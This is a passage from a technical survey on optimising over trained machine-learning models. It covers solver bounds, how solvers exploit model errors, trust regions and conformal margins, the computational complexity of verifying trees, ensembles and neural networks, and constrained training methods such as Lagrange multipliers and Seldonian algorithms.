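When $g = 0$, the true output is 0. With bounds of −1 and 1, the relaxed output can reach 0.5, and with bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 it can reach 500. A relaxed network with loose bounds can therefore produce outputs far from the true ones, and the solver has to keep splitting cases before it can rule out any of these outputs. With $N$ undecided units, there may be $2^N$ cases.

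The simplest way to get valid bounds is interval arithmetic, which considers each input separately and adds up the largest contributions for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower bound. For $z_4$ in the small network, whose input is $-z_1 + 2z_2$, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because $z_2$ can reach 1 only when $z_1$ is also 1. Fang and Serra note that finding the tightest possible bounds takes as much computation as solving the optimisation problem itself, so researchers have developed many methods that give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic with less computation than finding the tightest ones.

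Very loose bounds can even make the answer wrong. Turner, Chmiela and colleagues (2023), in *PySCIPOPT-ML*, give an example with bounds of minus and plus a billion. Solvers work with rounding tolerances and may accept $\delta = 10^{-6}$ as zero, which lets a unit whose true output is 0 have any output up to 1,000. They consider this uncommon in practice, because the solver usually fixes $\delta$ at exactly 0 or 1 as it splits the problem. A developer can catch such an error with little computation by running the original network on the solver's answer. Turner and colleagues also offer an encoding without bounds, which sets $h = g + s$ with $s \ge 0$ and allows at most one of $h$ and $s$ to be nonzero. However, the relaxed problem omits this last condition, so the solver can enforce it only by splitting.

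### How large a model a solver can handle

Turner and colleagues enlarged the models embedded in eight kinds of optimisation problem until SCIP, an open-source solver, needed more than 30 minutes to solve the problem. They added layers of 16 ReLU units to the neural networks and trees of depth five to the boosted ensembles, to a maximum of 15 layers or trees.

The size of the largest model the solver could handle varied widely between problems. In a problem of designing a car that would sell well, with three embedded models, it could handle networks of five layers with the big-M encoding but only two with the alternative encoding, and ensembles of at least 15 trees. In a water-treatment problem with 50 embedded models, it could handle eight layers with either encoding but only six trees. In a city-planning problem with 25 embedded models, it could handle two trees but not even the smallest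 network. It also failed with the smallest network in a problem of assigning computing jobs, although that problem had fewer networks than the water-treatment problem, with fewer inputs each. Model size alone therefore does not predict whether a problem is solvable, though in most cases the limit was a few small layers or trees.

Fang and Serra used the commercial solver Gurobi to study the effect of network size in more detail. Their example is a firm that divides a marketing budget among eight channels to maximise revenue. They generated 10,000 past decisions from their own formula so that they could compare predicted revenue with true revenue. They then produced 1,900 networks, each with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units. They pruned most of these by setting up to 90% of the weights to zero, smallest first, and briefly retraining the remaining weights.

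Among the networks with the best accuracy for their size, solve times rose steadily with the number of weights, while the resulting decisions improved less and less. Pruning did not improve the accuracy of networks with 10 units per layer. But among networks with 500 or more units per layer, only those with 80% or 90% of their weights pruned had the best accuracy for their size. The largest unpruned networks had almost ten times as many weights as any of these and predicted about as well as small networks. Pruning may leave most units undecided, so it does not necessarily reduce the number of yes-or-no variables. It can still save time because solvers work faster when most coefficients in a constraint are zero. Fang and Serra also advise trying a linear regression before any network.

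### How the optimiser exploits errors in the model

An exact encoding guarantees that the chosen regimen's predicted toxicity, $\hat t(x)$, is at most $\tau$, but what matters to the patient is the true toxicity, $t(x)$. A model with a small average error can be badly wrong at the chosen regimen, because the optimisation can favour regimens whose toxicity the model underestimates.

Suppose the toxicity limit is 30% and stronger doses lengthen survival. Among thousands of regimens with a true toxicity of 35%, the model will predict 29% for some. These regimens pass the learned constraint, and their predicted survival is longer than that of weaker regimens that actually meet the limit, so the solver tends to pick one of them. The same thing happens when the objective is learned. In Fang and Serra's marketing example, predicted revenue at the chosen spending was usually higher than true revenue.

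Maragno and colleagues measured the effect in a food-aid problem. The solver had to find the cheapest basket of 25 foods that met nutritional needs and had a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator supplied the true palatability, so they could check the chosen baskets. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data and on 100 chosen baskets, each for different prices. The last two columns concern a trust region, which keeps the solution close to the training data.

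| Model | Error, held-out data | Error, chosen baskets | Seconds to solve | Error, with trust region | Seconds, with trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.012 | 0.24 | 7.5 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 30 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 60 |
| ReLU network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.03 | 28.4 |

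The boosted trees were off by about 0.08 on ordinary data and by about 0.50 on the baskets the solver chose. With that error, a basket that passes the limit of 0.5 may be nearly inedible. Interpretability did not help, since the single decision tree had the largest error on the chosen baskets. The network was the most accurate throughout, but without the trust region it took over a thousand times as long as the tree.

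A solver can also improve the objective by violating requirements the developer left out. When Maragno and colleagues limited only the overall toxicity of chemotherapy, the estimated share of patient groups within the limit for blood toxicity fell from 81.2% under the actual treatments to 70.6%. Separate limits for each kind of toxicity prevented this drop.

### Trust regions and ensembles

The trust region in the table is the convex hull of the training data, which contains every weighted average of the recorded inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

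$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

These conditions are linear, but they add a variable for every data point, and the food-aid data had 121,589 points. Maragno and colleagues reduced the work by dividing the data into clusters and solving a separate problem for each. With 50 clusters, the solve time fell by 89%, and the baskets cost less than 0.25% more on average.

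A convex hull constraint guarantees only that the solution lies between recorded inputs. The hull can contain large regions without data, and the model can still be wrong where there are data. Even inside the hull, the decision tree's error on the chosen baskets was twice its error on held-out data. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) lists alternatives such as training a classifier to recognise the region covered by the data, or penalising distance from that region, though the penalty is only a soft constraint.

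Another response is to train several models on random samples of the data and require most of them to predict that the constraint holds. When Maragno and colleagues did this with 25 decision trees, requiring all 25 to agree, instead of at least half, raised true palatability by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%. An ensemble reduces the influence of one model's mistakes, but it doesn't formally guarantee that the constraint holds, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. It also makes the optimisation problem larger, because the solver needs a separate encoding of every model.

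### A conformal safety margin

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a safety margin and set its size using data held back from training. They rely on conformal prediction, a general method for turning a model's past errors into ranges with a stated reliability. One of their examples is a reactor that turns methane into benzene and must produce a flow of at least 50. They simulated 1,000 designs and used 800 of them to train two models. One model, $\hat y(x)$, predicts the flow, and the other, $\hat u(x)$, predicts how large the first model's error will be. For each of the other 200 designs they computed the ratio

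$$\frac{|\hat y(x_i) - y_i|}{\hat u(x_i)}.$$

For a reliability of 90%, the method takes the 181st smallest of the 200 ratios as $q$ and requires

$$\hat y(x) - q\,\hat u(x) \ge 50.$$

The margin is wider where the second model predicts larger errors. The solver has to encode only two models, no matter how many designs were used to calculate $q$.

Ovalle and colleagues prove that a solution that passes this test meets the true requirement with probability at least 90%, which would make the test a chance constraint. The proof assumes that, both among designs that truly meet the requirement and among those that truly miss it, passing the test is independent of whether the predicted range contains the true value. This assumption is too strong. If a design misses the requirement but passes the test, its true flow is below 50 and its whole predicted range is at or above 50, so the range cannot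 contain the true flow. The assumption can therefore hold only if designs that miss the requirement essentially never pass, which is a stronger claim than the theorem's conclusion.

Conformal prediction does support a weaker claim. If the developer calibrates separately on designs that miss the requirement, at most 10% of such designs pass on average, provided they come from the same distribution as the data. But if 900 of every 1,000 random designs miss the requirement, up to 90 of those could pass, along with at most 100 that meet it. The solver picks the cheapest design that passes, which could easily be one of the 90.

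The method nevertheless did well in tests. On 100 versions of the reactor problem with different costs, at least 90% of its solutions met the true requirement with each of four model types. Single models without a margin never reached 90%, and ensembles of up to 50 models came close only when the models were neural networks. With neural networks, the margin made the objective about 7% worse on average, and the problems took roughly a hundredth of the time to solve that they took with ensembles. In a second test, on food baskets, only the conformal method reached 90%, although the "true" palatability in that test came from another neural network. If the underlying model predicts poorly, the margin can become so wide that no design passes.

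A developer who can measure the true outcome at the chosen input, for example by running a detailed simulation, can check the solution directly. Fang and Serra mention using such measurements as new training data, then retraining the model and solving the problem again.

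## How hard checking is for trees, ensembles and neural networks

A solver optimising over a trained model and a verifier looking for a counterexample both have to search through the model's leaves or ReLU states. Complexity theory describes how search time grows with the size of the problem, and it explains why a rule that is quick to check on one decision tree can be very hard to check on a hundred trees or a neural network.

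### Polynomial time and NP-completeness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$. With $n^2$ steps, doubling the input quadruples the work, whereas with $2^n$ steps, increasing $n$ by just one doubles it. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this model have a counterexample?" is usually in NP, because a computer can check a counterexample by running the model on it. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

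The standard NP-complete problem is 3SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

$$(X_1 \vee X_2 \vee \neg X_4) \wedge (X_2 \vee \neg X_3 \vee \neg X_4) \wedge (\neg X_1 \vee X_3 \vee X_4).$$

Here $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Each bracketed group is a clause, and at least one of its three terms must be true. It is easy to check one choice of truth values, but $n$ variables allow $2^n$ choices.

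### Comparing the leaves of one tree

Each leaf of the lender's tree covers a range of incomes, a range of debts and a range of missed payments. To check the income rule, a program goes through the leaves in pairs. It skips a pair if their debt ranges or their missed-payment ranges don't overlap, because extra income alone cannot move an applicant from one leaf to the other. In the remaining pairs, the income ranges cannot overlap, since every applicant reaches exactly one leaf. The program checks that the leaf with the higher incomes scores at least as high as the other.

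Suppose one leaf gives a score of 60 to applicants with incomes up to 30,000 and debts below 10,000, and another gives 55 to those with incomes above 50,000 and debts between 5,000 and 20,000. Neither leaf depends on missed payments. If an applicant with a debt of 7,000 had their income rise from 30,000 to 51,000, their score would drop from 60 to 55, so the pair of leaves is a counterexample. If the second leaf covered only debts above 10,000, the pair would not be a counterexample, whatever the two scores were.

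A tree of depth 4 has at most $2^4 = 16$ leaves, and so at most $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ pairs of leaves. The work grows with the square of the number of leaves, so it is polynomial in the size of the tree. If the tree obeys the rule, the completed list of comparisons is a proof that it does.

### Why adding trees together makes the check hard

An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, and this is enough to make checking NP-complete. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian et al., 2015), a study of how an attacker might alter an input so that a classifier misjudges it, proves this for the problem of deciding whether an ensemble ever gives a positive score. The proof turns each clause of a 3SAT formula into a small tree.

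The tree for a clause tests the clause's three variables in turn. It returns 1 as soon as one of them makes the clause true, and $-m$ if none does, where $m$ is the number of clauses. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the trees' outputs add up to $m$. If at least one clause is false, the total is at most $(m - 1) - m = -1$. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution.

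A small change to the trees shows that the lender's income rule is equally hard to check. Each tree first tests whether income is above 30,000 and returns 0 if it is not. Above 30,000, the tree returns $-1$ if its clause is true and $m$ if it is false. When an applicant's income crosses 30,000, the total therefore goes from 0 to $-m$ if their other details satisfy the formula, and to at least 1 if they do not. The ensemble obeys the income rule exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking the rule is hard even though each tree has only five leaves and is easy to read.

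The leaf comparison works on a single tree because the tree's leaves are all of its regions. Each region of an ensemble combines one leaf from every tree, so the number of regions can multiply with each tree added. The ensemble could be rewritten as a single tree to allow the same comparison, but that tree could be far too large to store.

Some ensembles avoid this problem, such as additive models and ensembles in which every tree obeys the income rule on its own. But checking the trees one by one is not a complete test, because an ensemble can obey the rule even if some of its trees break it. For example, one tree's output may fall by 5 points where another's rises by 10.

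### From a logical formula to a ReLU network

In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues claimed that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete when the rules about inputs and outputs are linear inequalities. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof.

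The first half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, but its coordinates are real numbers, and they had not ruled out that writing them down might take an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any permitted input produces those states and breaks the rule. A network with few ReLUs is therefore easy to check, since ten ReLUs, for example, give only 1,024 lists to try.

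The second half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT. Sälzer and Lange's simplest construction turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with one hidden layer:

1. Each variable $X_i$ becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A negated variable $\neg X_i$ becomes $1 - x_i$.
2. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit, $c_j = \sigma(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3)$, where $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ are the values of its three terms. For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit gives 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
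3. Each input also feeds two more units, whose sum is $b_i = \sigma(\tfrac12 - x_i) + \sigma(x_i - \tfrac12)$. This equals ½ when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and is smaller for every value in between.
4. The network's output is $y = \sum_i b_i - \sum_j c_j$.

The output is at most $n/2$, and it equals $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The rule "$y$ stays below $n/2$ for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so any fast way to check the rule would also solve 3SAT quickly.

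The formula above has four variables and three clauses, so its network has 11 hidden units, and $n/2$ is 2. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ true and the other variables false, the input is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The third clause is false, so the output is $2 - 1 = 1$. Changing $x_4$ to 1 makes that clause true and raises the output to 2, which breaks the rule and gives a solution to the formula.

Without step 3, fractional inputs could make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable. For example, $(X \vee X \vee X) \wedge (\neg X \vee \neg X \vee \neg X)$ is contradictory, but at $x = ½$ each clause unit computes $\sigma(1 - 1.5) = 0$, so both clauses appear to be true. Katz and colleagues had included a component to prevent this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepted every value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired it in a slightly different way.

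The income rule is just as hard to check. Add an income input $i$ between 0 and 1 and let the score be $-\sigma(y - n/2 + i/4)$. If the formula has a solution, the score at that solution falls from 0 to −¼ as income rises from 0 to 1. If it has none, $y$ is always at least ⅓ below $n/2$, so the score is always 0.

Restricting the weights does not make the problem much easier either. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive number and one negative number, each chosen arbitrarily. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an extended version of their paper, shows that the problem stays in NP for all piecewise linear activation functions. The hardness comes from the ReLUs. Bollig points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that a network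 without them is linear, so a linear program can check it in polynomial time.

Bollig also considers the problem of deciding whether a network has no counterexample, which is coNP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that a network breaks a rule. If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, some networks satisfy their rule but have no short proof that they do.

### Finite precision, sequences and transformers

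These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that checking linear rules remains NP-complete with finite precision, even though there are then only finitely many inputs.

Henzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that checking rules about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, which seemed to show that finite precision makes checking harder. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is larger than NP. Alsmann and colleagues show that the extra difficulty arises only when the rules are bit-level and the network's precision is given as a separate instruction, such as "use 1,000,000 bits", which is far shorter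 than the numbers it calls for. If the network's weights are already in the chosen format, checking even bit-level rules is only NP-complete. This case seems more relevant, since real formats use 8, 16 or 32 bits.

Networks that read sequences of any length can be much harder to check. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step and updates an internal state), whether some sequence scores at least ½, which makes the problem undecidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformer encoders, which use the architecture behind current language models to read a whole text and return one answer. It is also undecidable whether any text makes such an encoder accept, for a common theoretical version in which attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions.

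| Model | Worst-case difficulty of finding a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Linear score or single tree, income rule | Polynomial time |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete |
| ReLU network with linear rules, exact or finite precision | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, limited text length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder, finite precision, any text length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
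| Recurrent network or theoretical transformer encoder, any length | Undecidable |

NEXPTIME is like NP except that certificates can be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For texts of limited length, checking is NP-complete if the problem's size includes the full length of the text and NEXPTIME-complete if it includes only the digits of the limit. A limit of one million words takes seven digits to write down, but a counterexample may take a million words.

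Deployed language models have finite precision and a maximum text length, so checking them is decidable in principle by trying every text. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Bollig notes that few researchers have worked on verifying transformers and that it is unclear what a useful specification would be.

### Defining interpretability by complexity

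In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about why a model in that class made a particular decision. For example, a refused applicant with three missed payments might ask whether any income and debt would have led to a different decision. Answering this means checking all incomes and debts with the missed payments held fixed, which is the same kind of problem as checking a hard constraint.

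*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) separates questions about one decision from questions about the model's overall logic. The income rule is the second kind because it concerns every applicant. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) take the same approach to additive models and ensembles.

The definition largely agrees with what most people think. Assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, Barceló and colleagues prove that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. A finer analysis suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Ensembles are also hard to check, which fits the usual view that a forest is opaque even if each of its trees is readable.

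Computational complexity describes how the difficulty of checking grows with size across a whole class of models, so it doesn't show whether a person can read a particular model. A huge tree is easy for a program to check but impossible for a person to read. A four-unit ReLU network is easy to follow, even though ReLU networks as a class are hard to check. A computer may also quickly produce an explanation with 500 conditions, which is too long to be useful to a reader.

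The ranking can also change with the question. Suppose a scoring table gives points for yes-or-no facts, and someone asks whether any patient can score exactly 1,000,003. If the points can be arbitrarily large whole numbers, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, even though a person can easily add up any one patient's score. For a tree, checking the scores on the leaves is enough. Barceló and colleagues likewise found no clear order between linear models and trees, because the order depended on the type of explanation. A person's ability to follow a model is at best a rough guide to whether a computer can check a particular rule, which is what matters for enforcing a hard constraint.

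### What worst-case results leave open

NP-completeness implies that no algorithm is fast on every model unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. The models developers train may still be easy to check. The networks and ensembles in these proofs encode logical puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on loan records would produce them. Kantchelian and colleagues make this point about ensembles trained by standard methods such as gradient boosting, and follow their hardness proof with an exact algorithm for finding the smallest change to an input that fools an ensemble.

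The difficulty also depends on the range of inputs the rule covers. In a network with 1,000 ReLUs, a rule about applicants very similar to one person might leave only 12 units undecided, so checking it would require solving at most 4,096 linear programs. A rule about all applicants might leave nearly every unit undecided.

The hardness results apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete. A sound but incomplete verifier, which may answer "unknown", can run in polynomial time. For instance, interval arithmetic bounds a network's output in one pass. The transformer verifiers that Sälzer and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were all incomplete, so even the undecidability result does not rule them out.

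Still, Sälzer and Lange doubt that anyone will find a useful class of networks that is always easy to check, because their proofs need so little structure. No theorem guarantees that trained networks are easy either, so we can only find out how hard a particular network is to check by running a verifier on it.

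## Training with constraints and what it guarantees

Checking a finished network can take too long, and a network trained only for accuracy may well break the rule anyway. Developers therefore try to build the rule into training. With deep networks they mostly use penalties or Lagrange multipliers, and both are easiest to follow on a problem with one parameter:

$$\min_w \; (w-3)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \le 1.$$

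Without the constraint the best value of $w$ is 3. With it, the answer is $w = 1$, where the objective equals 4.

### Penalties and multipliers

A quadratic penalty adds $c \max(0, w-1)^2$ to the objective. For $w$ above 1, the derivative of the total is $2(w-3) + 2c(w-1)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$w = \frac{3 + c}{1 + c}.$$

The result is 2 for $c = 1$, 1.2 for $c = 9$ and 1.02 for $c = 99$. No finite $c$ gives exactly 1, because the penalty is flat at $w = 1$ while the objective is still falling there, so a small violation always lowers the total. A very large $c$ makes the violation negligible but slows training. With $c = 99$, gradient descent diverges unless its step size is below 0.01, and steps that small also slow the training of parameters unrelated to the constraint.

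A linear penalty, $c(w-1)$, gives $w = 3 - c/2$, which equals the limit of 1 only when $c = 4$. With $c = 3$, $w$ is 1.5 and the constraint fails. With $c = 5$, $w$ is 0.5, which satisfies the constraint but makes the objective worse than necessary.

The multiplier method finds the right coefficient during training. It replaces $c$ with a variable $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, to form the Lagrangian $(w-3)^2 + \lambda(w-1)$. Dual ascent then alternates two steps. It minimises the Lagrangian over $w$, which gives $w = 3 - \lambda/2$, and then adjusts the multiplier according to the violation:

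$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta(w - 1)).$$

Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with step size $\eta = 1$, the multiplier goes through 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 while $w$ goes through 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. The remaining gap halves at each step, so $w$ approaches 1 and $\lambda$ approaches 4. Any step size between 0 and 4 leads to the same answer, but the speed varies. The final multiplier also measures how quickly the best objective falls as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best objective by about $4 \times 0.01$.

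### Non-convex problems and rates

Dual ascent works smoothly here because the problem is convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a non-convex example where it fails: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the objective is about 0.87. But for any coefficient $c$, $\cos x + c \sin x$ is smallest at an end of the range, so no choice of $c$ gives $\pi/6$. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the constraint, and for $c$ above 1 it is at 0, where the objective is at its worst.

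Dual ascent never converges on this problem. While $\lambda$ is below 1, $x$ stays at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, $x$ jumps to 0 and $\lambda$ starts to fall again. Ramirez and colleagues obtained the right answer at every limit they tried by damping the multiplier updates, which is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. The theory they cite for this method guarantees convergence only from a starting point close to a solution, and nobody training a deep network knows whether their starting point is close enough.

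Constraints on rates cause a different problem. A rate's gradient is usually zero, so it gives gradient descent no information about how to reduce the rate. Suppose a network wrongly diagnoses 60 of 300 healthy patients. A tiny change to one weight shifts every patient's score slightly but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the false positive rate stays at exactly 20%.

Developers often replace the count of false positives with a smoother function. If a positive score $s$ means a diagnosis, the hinge function $\max(0, 1 + s)$ is at least 1 for every patient diagnosed, so its average over healthy patients is an upper bound on the false positive rate. The bound can be very loose, since a healthy patient with a score of 4 counts as five false positives. A network trained to keep the bound below 20% may have a much lower false positive rate than required and so miss more sick patients.

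### The proxy-constraint game

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, observed that the weight update needs a gradient of the constraint but the multiplier update needs only its value. They treat training as a game in which one player chooses the weights $\theta$ and the other chooses the multipliers. With $g_0$ for the objective, $g_i$ for the true constraints and $\tilde g_i$ for smooth upper bounds on them, called proxy constraints, the weight player minimises

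$$\lambda_1 g_0(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_{i+1}\, \tilde g_i(\theta)$$

and the multiplier player maximises $\sum_i \lambda_{i+1}\, g_i(\theta)$. The multipliers are non-negative and add up to 1. Because they respond to the actual count, the pressure on the weights eases once the true rate meets its limit, even if the hinge bound is still above it.

A non-convex game may have no equilibrium at a single choice of weights and multipliers, but it can still have one if the weight player randomises. In the cosine example, the equilibrium has $\lambda = 1$ and picks $x = 0$ or $x = \pi/2$ with equal probability. The average of $\sin x$ is then exactly 0.5, and the average objective is 0.5, which is better than the 0.87 of the best single $x$ that satisfies the constraint. But half of the draws give $x = \pi/2$, which violates the constraint by the largest possible amount.

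Cotter and colleagues' method also produces a stochastic classifier, which picks one of several trained models at random for each case and meets the constraints on average over these picks. They prove that $m$ constraints require at most $m + 1$ models, which a linear program selects from those saved during training. Averaging makes sense for a false positive rate, but it doesn't help with the lender's income rule because one of the models could still give a richer applicant a lower score.

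They tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. For each of four groups, the model had to identify high earners at a rate at least 95% of its rate for high earners overall. The table shows the two groups for which an unconstrained model missed this target.

| Method | Test error | Women, training | Women, test | Black people, training | Black people, test |
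|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge bound for both players | 15.5% | 104% | 106% | 105% | 111% |
| Proxy constraints | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The proxy method met the target on the training data without increasing the error, whereas the hinge bound overshot and made the model less accurate. On the test data, the proxy method narrowly missed the target for both groups. This experiment used linear models. The convergence proof requires either convex functions or an oracle that can nearly minimise any weighted sum of the objective and the constraints. Cotter and colleagues replace the oracle with ordinary gradient descent when they train a neural network, and they acknowledge that this substitution has no guarantee on non-convex problems.

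### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty with a fixed coefficient is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. Their criticism applies to weighted sums, such as the linear penalty above. They exempt classical methods that penalise only the violation, such as the quadratic penalty.

One of their arguments is that a suitable coefficient takes work to find. In one test, the average predicted probability of a class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the penalised model that came nearest to it. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a suitable coefficient,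 but each attempt requires a full training run. In another test, which required half of a network's weights to be zero, the search for a coefficient took seven runs. Updating multipliers lengthened a run by only about 2% to 5%.

They also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Raising a stated limit visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning. This seems to describe common practice accurately, but a developer who trains with a penalty can still publish the limit and test the finished model against it. The argument supports stating the requirement openly more than it supports any particular training method.

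Ramirez and colleagues consider several objections. Penalties suit preferences that have no clear threshold, and they are often good enough. Multipliers can oscillate or diverge, especially when the developer estimates violations from small batches of data, and damping them adds new settings to tune. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. The authors answer that penalties have the same weakness, which is true, but someone who needs the constraint to hold in use still has no assurance that it will.

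### Constrained learning theory

Learning theory asks how much data a developer needs before results on a sample carry over to the population. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend it to constraints. A method succeeds by their definition if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw of the training data, its model satisfies these conditions:

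- Its average loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best that any model in the class can achieve under the constraints.
- It exceeds the limit of each average constraint by at most $\varepsilon$.
- It satisfies each constraint on individual inputs, except on a set of inputs with total probability at most $\varepsilon$.

They prove that solving the constrained problem on the training data achieves this if the losses are bounded and the number of samples from each distribution is at least

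$$C \, \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The formula has the same form without constraints, so in this sense constraints don't make learning harder. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as much data.

This theorem assumes that the developer can solve the constrained problem, which is difficult with a deep network. Another theorem covers the dual problem, which the multiplier method is meant to solve. It assumes that the losses are bounded, change at a limited rate and are convex in the model's output, and that the objective is strongly convex in that output. The networks must also be able to closely approximate every function in some convex class, and at least one network must satisfy the constraints by a margin. A solution then exceeds the limits by no more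 than under the previous theorem, but its loss may be higher, by an amount that depends on how good the approximation is and how large the multipliers are.

Chamon and Ribeiro's convergence result also assumes that the algorithm nearly minimises the Lagrangian before each multiplier update. In their experiments, they instead updated the multipliers after each pass through the data, and they say that the convergence guarantee then no longer applies.

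In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study constraints on individual inputs and show that rare inputs can strongly affect the best achievable loss yet be missing from any sample of reasonable size. To address this, they cap the multipliers, which amounts to relaxing the constraint at a few inputs where it is hardest to satisfy. Their guarantee still allows violations with total probability $\varepsilon$.

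### Seldonian algorithms

Philip Thomas and colleagues take a different approach, which they set out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and in an article in *Science* in 2019. They call their algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines an undesirable behaviour through a function $g$ that is positive when a model shows it, and chooses a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. If the algorithm $a$ turns a dataset $D$ into a model $a(D)$, it must ensure that

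$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the dataset. The algorithm may also return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable.

A common design trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Suppose the false positive rate must not exceed 20%, $\delta$ is 5%, and the test part contains 1,000 healthy patients. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of

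$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.039,$$

so the algorithm returns the model only if it wrongly diagnoses at most 161 of the 1,000. The apnea scoring table described earlier, which met its 20% limit in training and exceeded it on new patients, had no such margin.

This test requires the test patients to be independent draws from the population on which the model will be used. The developer also must not keep submitting new candidates to the same test data until one passes. The test does not require convexity or successful training, since a badly trained candidate fails. Some versions replace Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which allows a smaller margin but assumes the sample average is roughly normally distributed.

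### Averages and individual inputs

Boero and colleagues point out that a constraint on an average does not limit how often violations occur or how large they are at particular inputs. With several constraints, a model can meet every average while violating at least one constraint on every input. For instance, it could slightly break one rule for half of the applicants and another rule for the other half, if it satisfies each rule in the remaining half by enough to keep the average within its limit.

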